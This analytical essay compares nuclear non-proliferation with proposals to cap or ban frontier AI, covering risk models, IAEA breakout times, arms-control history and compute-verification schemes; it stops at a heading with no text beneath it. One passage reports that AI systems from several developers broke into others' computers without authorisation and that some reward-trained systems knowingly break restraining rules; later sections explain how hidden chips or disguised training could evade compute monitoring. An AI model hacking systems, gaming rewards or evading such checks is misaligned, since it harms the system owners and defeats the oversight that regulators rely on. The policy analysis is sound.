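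Fifteen years after their first paper, Brito and Intriligator (1996) took a more cautious view of such models in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*. They point out that the total risk of war can rise even if each state becomes less likely to attack when another gets the bomb, because the new nuclear state is also a possible attacker. If nine nuclear states become ten, and all are equally likely to start a war, the total risk falls only if each becomes more than 10 per cent less likely to do so. A model would therefore have to predict the size of the change, which most models in economics and political science cannot do. Brito and Intriligator conclude that accidents and other unintended events probably matter more than deliberate war in assessing the effects of proliferation.

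In related work, they had argued that some arms races could lead to peace and some disarmament to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that these results depend on doubtful assumptions about when a nuclear attack can be deterred and what a nuclear war would be like.

### A toy model of both dangers

In *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf thinks nuclear weapons have both stabilising and destabilising effects, so policy has to trade one off against the other. He complained that scholars were arguing over which effects were stronger and paying too little attention to what follows if both exist.

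A simple formula can show what such a trade-off looks like. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let A be the danger that a sole holder abuses its power, and suppose that this danger shrinks in proportion as other holders appear. Let B be the danger that each holder adds through accidents, theft or recklessness. Then:

risk = A/n + Bn

The table sets A at 20 per cent and compares two values of B.

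| Holders | Risk if B = 1% | Risk if B = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 25% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 9% | 25% |
| 5 | 9% | 29% |
| 9 | 11.2% | 47.2% |

Risk is lowest at four or five holders in one case and at two in the other. In general, the safest number is near the square root of A/B. The curve is quite flat near its lowest point. If B is 1 per cent, anything from three holders to seven gives a risk between 9 and 10 per cent, so it matters little whether a club has four members or six. It matters much more whether B is 1 or 5 per cent, and nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of five.

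The weakest part of the formula is A/n, which assumes that two holders halve the danger of tyranny. Two holders might restrain each other, but they might also divide the world between them or each oppress its own people. The result also depends on who they are. A second holder with independent courts and a free press is a better check than a third that obeys the first.

Counting the danger of war between holders also changes the best number of holders. If each pair adds half a percentage point of risk, the best number in the B = 1% case falls from four or five to three. If nuclear deterrence makes pairs safer, as Waltz thought, the best number rises.

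The formula also counts an accident that destroys a city and a dictatorship that lasts for centuries as one catastrophe each, although the harms differ greatly in size. It leaves out the harm done in changing the number of holders, although forcing a state to give up its weapons may take a war. It also cannot be applied to zero holders, because A/n is undefined when n is zero. Knopf adds that the debate neglects the economic costs of nuclear programmes and their damage to health and the environment, which governments should expect even if they never use the weapons.

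### Nuclear weapons and war since 1945

Scholars have tested the theories by comparing pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found support for both camps. When only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, they were more likely to have military disputes and wars. When both had them, the odds of war dropped sharply. The paper also supports the "stability–instability paradox", in which two nuclear states may feel freer to fight on a small scale because neither expects a large war.

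Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used methods they considered more suitable and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war, nor significantly more or less likely to have smaller clashes.

Bell and Miller are surely right that nobody should believe the earlier figure. Pairs of nuclear states have accumulated roughly 1,500 pair-years, depending on when each country counts as having the bomb. If ordinary pairs of states went to war once in 1,000 pair-years and the bomb had no effect, we would expect about 1.5 wars between nuclear states, with a 22 per cent chance of none. The record is therefore too short to show that the bomb makes war millions of times less likely. It is also too short to rule out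 a smaller but useful effect, so "not significantly less likely" doesn't mean that the bomb has no effect.

Bell and Miller did confirm part of the case against further holders, finding that pairs of states with only one nuclear power had more low-level conflict, though not more war. A summary of the study published by the London School of Economics (LSE 2013) attributes this to new nuclear states expanding their interests and starting disputes with countries they had not fought before. There was little sign that they relied on the bomb's protection to attack stronger enemies. The summary concludes that proliferation is neither as dangerous nor as stabilising as many theorists suppose.

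#### India and Pakistan

The result also depends on whether a researcher counts one small war. In May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. By most counts the fighting killed at least 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war in these statistics. Kargil is the only war between nuclear states in the data, so a researcher who leaves it out finds none.

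*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* reasonably cites Kargil as a case of restraint. India bombed the intruders but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control, and Pakistan withdrew in July 1999. But Pakistan started the operation when both countries already had the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear states avoid any fighting that might escalate.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. After gunmen murdered 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan that it linked to militants. Over four days they attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

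This fighting killed dozens of people rather than thousands, so it would not count as a war in most statistics. Supporters of deterrence can point out that both governments stopped quickly. But India had gone much further than in 1999, when it would not send its aircraft across the line. Governments may conclude from each crisis that ends safely that they can go further in the next one. If so, the record of small clashes is a poor guide to later crises.

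### False alarms and a long lucky run

The best-known false alarms happened to the two largest nuclear powers. In November 1979 a training exercise made live computers at the American air defence headquarters show a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase opened.

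These incidents required both a warning system and forces ready to fire before enemy missiles landed. A tenth holder that kept its warheads on submarines and had no plan to launch on warning would therefore add little to this danger, though it could still have other accidents. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile had no warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate, but while it was in the air it was not obvious that it was unarmed or that Pakistan would hold back.

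Historians know more about American accidents than about those of other countries because the United States has released many of its records. Nobody outside China, Pakistan or North Korea can say how many false alarms those countries have had. The known cases therefore cannot show whether new holders are more careless than old ones.

Researchers have also tried to estimate the danger by adding up the ways a war could start. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* lists 14 related scenarios, some involving false alarms and others a deliberate first strike. *What Are the Odds* (2018) separates a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war from one that an accident or misperception sets off. Breaking the risk down this way is more realistic than using a single value for p, but most of the events have happened rarely or never, so experts still have to guess their probabilities.

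The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union became the second holder in 1949, but this is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting this far without a war would still have been 46 per cent.

The record of accidents is just as inconclusive. The nuclear powers have held their weapons for about 500 holder-years in total, and none has destroyed a city by accident. A yearly risk much above 0.6 per cent per holder is therefore unlikely, because it would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of causing at least one such disaster by now. But the record is consistent with almost any lower risk. Nine holders would have a 93 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident in the next 50 years if the yearly risk per holder were 0.6 per cent, and a 4 per cent chance if it were 0.01 per cent.

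Rendall and colleagues warn that governments have come to act as though deterrence will always work, when it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. Near-certain failure follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however small, but not necessarily if the risk keeps falling, for example because states take their missiles off high alert.

The only nuclear attacks happened in August 1945, when there was one holder and its enemy could not retaliate. This is evidence for the arguments of Waltz and of Bueno de Mesquita and Riker. It is a single case, from the end of a world war that had already killed tens of millions of people, but it is still a reason not to assume that one holder is the safest number.

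### When holders fail together

The accident calculations so far assume that holders fail independently. This is a fair first guess for nuclear states, which use different equipment and keep their procedures secret from one another, though Britain and the United States share a good deal. It is a much worse guess for AI companies, which train their models in similar ways, hire each other's staff, and buy data and testing from some of the same contractors.

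In 2026, AI systems from several developers, including OpenAI and Meta, broke into other organisations' computers without authorisation. None of these intrusions was a catastrophe, so they do not provide a value for p. They show that small losses of control over AI systems are already fairly common, but nobody has reliable figures for how often they lead to large ones.

It is less clear whether the intrusions had a common cause. Suppose five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of such an incident in a year. Two or more would have one in the same year only about 8 per cent of the time. If the chance were 50 per cent each, the figure would be 81 per cent. Several incidents in one year therefore suggest either that the risk is high for every developer or that something they share is causing the failures. Companies may also have searched their records more carefully after a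 competitor's disclosure, which would make the incidents look more closely connected than they were.

A shared training method is a plausible cause. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a result. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward, and they cite reports on incidents in 2026 as evidence that some systems knowingly break the rules meant to restrain them. If the method encourages this behaviour, careful managers alone will not make a company that uses it safe. A mistake by a contractor that sets up tests for several companies could also affect all of them at once.

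Shared causes make accidents less frequent but more serious. If all holders always failed together, 30 of them would have no more accidents than one, so the chance in the first table would be 5 per cent over 50 years instead of 78. If half of each holder's risk came from a fault they all share, nine holders would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one accident instead of 36. But about a tenth of the accidents would affect all nine at once, leaving no developer with a sound system to help repair the damage.

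The unilateralist's curse changes in the same way if holders make the same errors of judgement. A group of companies that read the same research and trust the same tests is less likely to include one that is far more optimistic than the rest, so fewer will act alone. They are also more likely to all be wrong together, in which case a vote among them would not catch the mistake.

Shared methods weaken the case for reducing the number of AI developers to prevent accidents. If most of the risk comes from a method they all use, cutting nine companies to three would leave most of it in place, while correcting the method would make all nine safer. A regulator therefore needs to know how many developers there are, what caused each intrusion, and which other companies use the same methods or contractors.

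## Verification, and the case for having no holder

If every holder adds some danger, the safest number of holders may be zero. Nobody can steal or mishandle a technology that does not exist, and governments have no reason to race for it if they are sure nobody else is racing. It is hard for them to be sure, and a ban on the technology or a cap on its development works only if other governments can detect cheating early enough to stop it.

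### The breakout test

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that other states must be able to discover forbidden work, and disrupt it, before it significantly changes the balance of power. As an inequality:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time starts with the violator's first forbidden step and ends when other governments are convinced that something is wrong. Response time is how long those governments then take to agree on sanctions or an attack and make it work. Breakout time starts at the same first step and ends when the violator has a usable capability. Detection and response together must take less time than breakout. This test also applies to a club that inspects outsiders and to an international body that guards plants on a member's territory.

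The IAEA has put numbers on part of it. The agency counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb after losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that the state already has the necessary plants. Its safeguards glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
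|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that diverted 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the core of a bomb ten days later. Inspectors who only just met their detection goal would find out 20 days after that. Spent fuel and low-enriched uranium take longer to turn into bomb parts, but the detection goal for each is as long as the slowest estimate for making the parts, so it leaves no time for a response. The goals may deter a state that fears getting caught, but they would not stop one ready to move fast. In practice the agency often does better, because it visits sensitive plants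 more frequently and its cameras record what happens between visits.

Measurement errors are also a bigger problem at large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error in the inspectors' measurements would leave 80 kg unaccounted for, which is ten significant quantities.

Lengthening the breakout time is usually the most dependable way to pass the test, because faster detection helps little if governments then hesitate. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by limiting the country's centrifuges and its stock of low-enriched uranium, so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and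 about 42 kg of this is enough for one bomb if enriched further. American officials had by then estimated that Iran needed only a week or two to enrich enough for a bomb. Inspectors had measured the stock, but other governments would have had almost no time to act if it had disappeared.

Inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because the last steps to a bomb are hard to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing need large buildings or give off detectable emissions, whereas a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. But a state can hide the material too. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access in states that consent.

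Allison and Herzog worry that AI will help evaders more than inspectors, because commercial models improve steadily, while inspection methods have tended to improve in jumps, each after a crisis. They illustrate this with a numerical model in which detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. Nobody has measured either number, so the model shows how inspectors could lose their lead but can't be used to predict when.

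### Why openness can be dangerous

An inspection strict enough to catch cheating may also help an enemy plan an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off explains much of why states keep arming when a deal would save both sides money. If a state would have to reveal more than it safely can to prove its compliance, it and its rival cannot reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it.

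They trace the problem in the diplomacy over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 war. Saddam Hussein had got rid of most of his banned weapons but would not let inspectors confirm it. He told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had feared the inspectors would show Iran where to do the most damage. He had some reason to worry about inspectors, because American intelligence had used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on the forces that protected him, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces in December 1998.

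The trade-off is milder for some weapons. An inspector can count missile submarines in port without learning where they will hide at sea, which made it easier for the superpowers to limit them. The trade-off is extremely severe for cyber weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that these get almost all their value from secrecy, and an inspector who has seen one can tell his own government which flaw to repair. AI falls in between. Counting a rival's chips reveals little that would help an attacker except their location, but anyone who examines a training run closely will see methods worth stealing.

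### The case for a ban

A ban makes most sense for a technology that threatens its owner as well as the owner's enemies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that superintelligence is such a technology. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

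The argument for having no holder starts from the fact that nobody knows how to give an AI system goals that will reliably stay what its makers intended. If that is so, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence first, because it would do as much harm if a careful democracy lost control of it as if a reckless dictatorship did. A small club or a joint international project would face the same problem.

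A ban on training also acts when control is easiest, before a dangerous model exists. At that stage, governments mainly have to watch for attempts to train one. Once it exists, they have to worry about copies of its weights and about what every large computer is running. Unlike a club, a ban also treats all countries alike.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

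Cheating becomes more valuable when others comply, because a lone cheat would have a monopoly. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that countries in a world without nuclear weapons would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice, so a crisis could set off a race to be first. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly worry that a cap on AI could hold many competitors level just below it, each a short step from a decisive advance.

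The MIRI researchers can answer that a secret superintelligence would also be a disaster for the government that built it. But that should deter only governments that share their view of the danger, and those are the least likely to cheat.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most successful verified ban on a whole class of weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, which had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, confirmed in July 2023 that the last of about 72,000 declared tonnes had been destroyed. The United States was the last to finish, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. Scher and colleagues report that governments also declared 97 production plants, and that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

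Inspectors have had much less success with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. In 2018, a year after inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with another nerve agent, according to the British government. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, but no government had done so by 2025.

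The convention survived these failures because a hidden stock of nerve agent can kill many people without changing the balance of power, so other states can tolerate discovering it late. A ban on superintelligence might collapse after one such failure.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and began expanding its own programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn the scale of the programme until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years after the expansion began.

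Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. This objection fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because a vaccine plant and a germ weapons plant use much the same equipment, and inspectors would have to look very closely to tell them apart.

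### Have great powers ever accepted verified limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and say that none has ever made the great powers accept verified limits on developing a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a counterexample, since nuclear weapons did the same job better. British analysts thought that germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is not a counterexample either, because the defences it limited did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

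The Chemical Weapons Convention also fits the pattern, because the great powers that accepted its inspectors had better weapons. So does the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range land-based missiles, since both kept other missiles that could reach the same targets. But for thirteen years that treaty also let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as intrusive as the IAEA's.

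The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap dozens of them and largely stop building new ones for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors but hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so rivals had plenty of time to notice and respond. The navies began to compete in cruisers instead, and Japan left the system in 1936.

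The claim passes this test, though partly because it has so many conditions. A sceptic can find a substitute for almost any weapon in hindsight, such as cruisers for battleships. Very few weapons have been both decisive and irreplaceable, so the record of failure includes only a handful of real opportunities for a ban, the clearest being the atomic bomb in 1946. That record is a good reason to expect great powers to resist a ban on advanced AI, but weak evidence that they would never accept one. The naval treaty also suggests that a ban is easier when the weapon takes a long time to build in a place everyone can see.

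### What outsiders can see of AI

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because developers cannot build frontier AI without it.

New chips are the easiest to track. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory. Chips already sold would be harder to find, and inspectors would need sales records, interviews with technicians and, where necessary, help from the police.

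Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size, heat and demand for electricity. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites of that size quickly, and probably sites with 10,000 chips too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

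Copied weights and new training methods leave almost no visible trace. Finding a data centre does not show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model.

Inspectors could make secret training harder by requiring slow cables between groups of chips. These would largely prevent training on many chips, which requires the chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. But developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers for the developer to score. From outside, this can look much like serving customers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that inspectors could catch secret development by checking only totals, such as the number of training operations or the share of computing spent on training.

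Newer designs would check the work itself while keeping it confidential. Two of them, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers attach a tap to every cable that carries data between the data centre and the outside world.
2. The tap records a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the data afterwards. The operator keeps the data.
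3. An auditor later picks some of the fingerprints and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator sends the data to a sealed facility with no outside connections, where computers can repeat the declared work and check that the results match.
5. The inspectors learn whether the operator followed the rules, and ideally nothing else.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because the taps and the checking equipment are separate from them. If this worked, it would greatly ease the trade-off between openness and security, but it would not help with data centres that inspectors did not know about.

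Controls built into the chips are further off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be available in months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes chips that automatically enforce a limit on training, but acknowledges that such hardware is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices.

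### A hidden training run

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. With N chips, the run takes:

5 × 10²⁶ / (N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds

The table also gives the time for a much smaller run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

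| Hidden chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 7 hours |

Other governments would have about four years to find and stop a project with 10,000 chips. A project with 100,000 chips would be easier to find, but they would have only 145 days. If they took 90 days to detect it and another 60 to agree on and carry out a response, they would be five days late.

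Several things could shorten these times. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, and less precise arithmetic can double the speed again. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. A cheat could also start from a stolen model and only add to its training. Spreading the chips over many small sites is possible too, although it would slow the work. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is plausible, since the highest estimates of smuggling into China in 2024 alone were several hundred thousand.

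As the last column shows, 10,000 hidden chips could break the cap in three days, but breaking the cap is not the same as building a superintelligence. The risk depends on how far the cap lies below the amount of computing a superintelligence would take, and nobody knows that amount. Scher and colleagues cite this uncertainty as their reason for setting the cap so low.

### The MIRI draft

Their agreement would begin with the United States and China and try to bring in everybody else. It sorts training by size:

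- Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10²⁴ training operations by mid-2025, but would limit further training of them to 10²³ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would forbid another model like it.

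Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025 and, by the draft's figures, would need about two years to reach the cap. Owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors could install cameras and meters, much as the IAEA uses 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

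The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, monitoring that the consultants of 1946 thought Americans would find obnoxious. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, which is few enough to follow. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

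The provision for surprise inspections has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's executive council had approved the inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first members. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Washington and Beijing would still have their own spies and satellites, and the draft forbids each to interfere with the other's. But in a dispute over a hidden data centre, they would again be accusing each other on the basis of secret evidence.

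### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a cap that would leave many holders in place. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a story, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project and used to work at OpenAI, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and in the scenario the economy at times almost doubles in a year.

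80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, lists the plan's four principles. Governments would forbid the very fast progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. Companies would publish what they did in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stayed private. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up with the leaders. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added while it was in force.

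| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of new frontier models | None | Several companies in several countries |
| Limit | 10²⁴ training operations | A pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts |
| Research | Bans work that would advance general AI | Continues in the open |
| Enforcement | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Each country regulates its own companies and checks the others |
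| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | To about 2040, or longer if safety problems remain |

Plan A's limit on abilities is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to apply. An inspector can count a training run's operations before it begins but cannot yet measure the abilities it will produce. As a simpler first step, Kokotajlo suggests that companies might have to reserve 80 per cent of their computing for customers and use only 20 per cent for research.

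To make progress reversible, each government could hold a switch that disables its rival's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The idea accounts for response time, which most proposals do not. It is less clear why Mongolia and Canada would agree to host data centres that a foreign power might attack.

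Kokotajlo thinks verification is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring would add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary, says the plan aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips. If the world had 20 million chips like the H100, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be 300,000. Under the assumptions above, that many could still finish the large training run in 48 days if one cheat controlled them all.

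Kokotajlo answers that a secret project could not keep pace with the open ones. This is an advantage over the MIRI draft, under which lawful developers stop advancing and a cheater only has to reach dangerous capabilities. But Plan A also brings every lawful holder much closer to superintelligence. By the mid-2030s, a government that openly broke the agreement would have expert-level AI to do its research, and its breakout time might be very short. Stopping it would then depend on whether its rivals were willing to use the switches.

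### Objections and replies

Many people first object that governments would have to spy on everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supports Plan A, replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would mainly cover special chips costing around 40,000 dollars each, so phones and laptops would not count. That is a good answer for the chip controls, but it does not address the objection to the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, under which a government would decide what scientists may study and publish.

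Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse such powers but think the alternative is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This comparison will not convince anyone who thinks that outcome is unlikely.

Both plans also keep the world's AI chips, which makes breakout time short. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, and the breakout test would be easy to pass. They decided against it because people would lose AI services they already use, and governments would be even less likely to sign. Instead, they would allow limits on annual chip production, so that nobody could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

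A cap on training gives less protection once existing models are themselves dangerous. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of the time could speed up work on superintelligence much. That may soon change, since Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If existing models could do such research, inspectors would have to check what those models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones, and the MIRI researchers warn that this might prove impossible.

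The largest obstacle is that neither government has agreed to anything of the kind. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and Plan A gives an agreement like this a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

Opinion inside the industry has begun to shift towards international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organisation, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through such coordination. The IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

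Preparation matters because the verification tools do not yet exist and, according to the news summary of Plan A, would take one or two years to develop. Governments that decided on a ban tomorrow would have to either keep inspectors permanently inside the data centres, using methods that nobody has tried against a determined state, or switch off the chips. Inspectors can check a shutdown much more easily, but it would also stop the AI services that people already use.

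## Whether the benefits can be shared without the danger

A shutdown would sacrifice benefits because dangerous and useful AI run on the same chips, much as bombs and power stations can depend on the same enrichment plants. Governments could control either technology much more easily if they could keep the useful part and withhold the rest.

### Two dimensions of dual use

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual use doesn't help much in judging how hard it is to control. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), rate technologies on two scales instead.

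*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. It is high if the two look different, are developed and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. *Integration* is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper and people find more uses for it.

If outsiders cannot tell a technology's harmless uses from its dangerous ones, they have to inspect more closely to catch cheating. But when the technology is everywhere, close inspection reveals too much. An inspector looking for armed drones in a factory, for example, would also learn how the country makes its other drones.

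| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: fewest obstacles to agreement | Nuclear and chemical technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft and tanks: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors | Cyber weapons, recent drones and spacecraft: the "dead zone" |

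Agreement is hardest in the dead zone, because states need close inspection but cannot safely allow it. Spacecraft entered this zone in the 1970s. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by then armed forces and shipping companies were coming to rely on satellites. Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. Arms control became easier for rockets over the same period, because the superpowers moved their missiles into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known launch pads.

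Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapons technologies, some more than once because the technology changed. Only one of their five dead-zone cases produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The pattern is suggestive, but they also count the lack of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, when there may be no treaty simply because no government wanted one.

### Where nuclear technology and AI fall

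Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart because they need much the same plants until the last stages of making a weapon, and a state with a stock of fissile material can quickly turn it into weapons. But nuclear technology has few uses. Armed forces use nuclear weapons for little except deterrence, and the civilian economy uses nuclear technology mainly to generate electricity at isolated sites. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

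Frontier AI is worse on both scales. A bank and a thief can use the same model to find flaws in the bank's software. Converting a civilian model to harmful use may require only removing its safeguards. AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who studied a model's workings might learn about many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect efforts to control military AI to fail.

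Their forecast goes beyond their evidence, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as largely that kind. They also treat AI as one thing, although millions of people use it and only a few companies train the largest models. Inspecting those companies' training runs should therefore expose less than inspecting every use. The proposed methods for checking a data centre's work without revealing it would reduce the exposure further.

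For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession. But governments can then respond only after the damage is done. A company that runs a model on its own servers can act earlier, because it sees each request before the model answers.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

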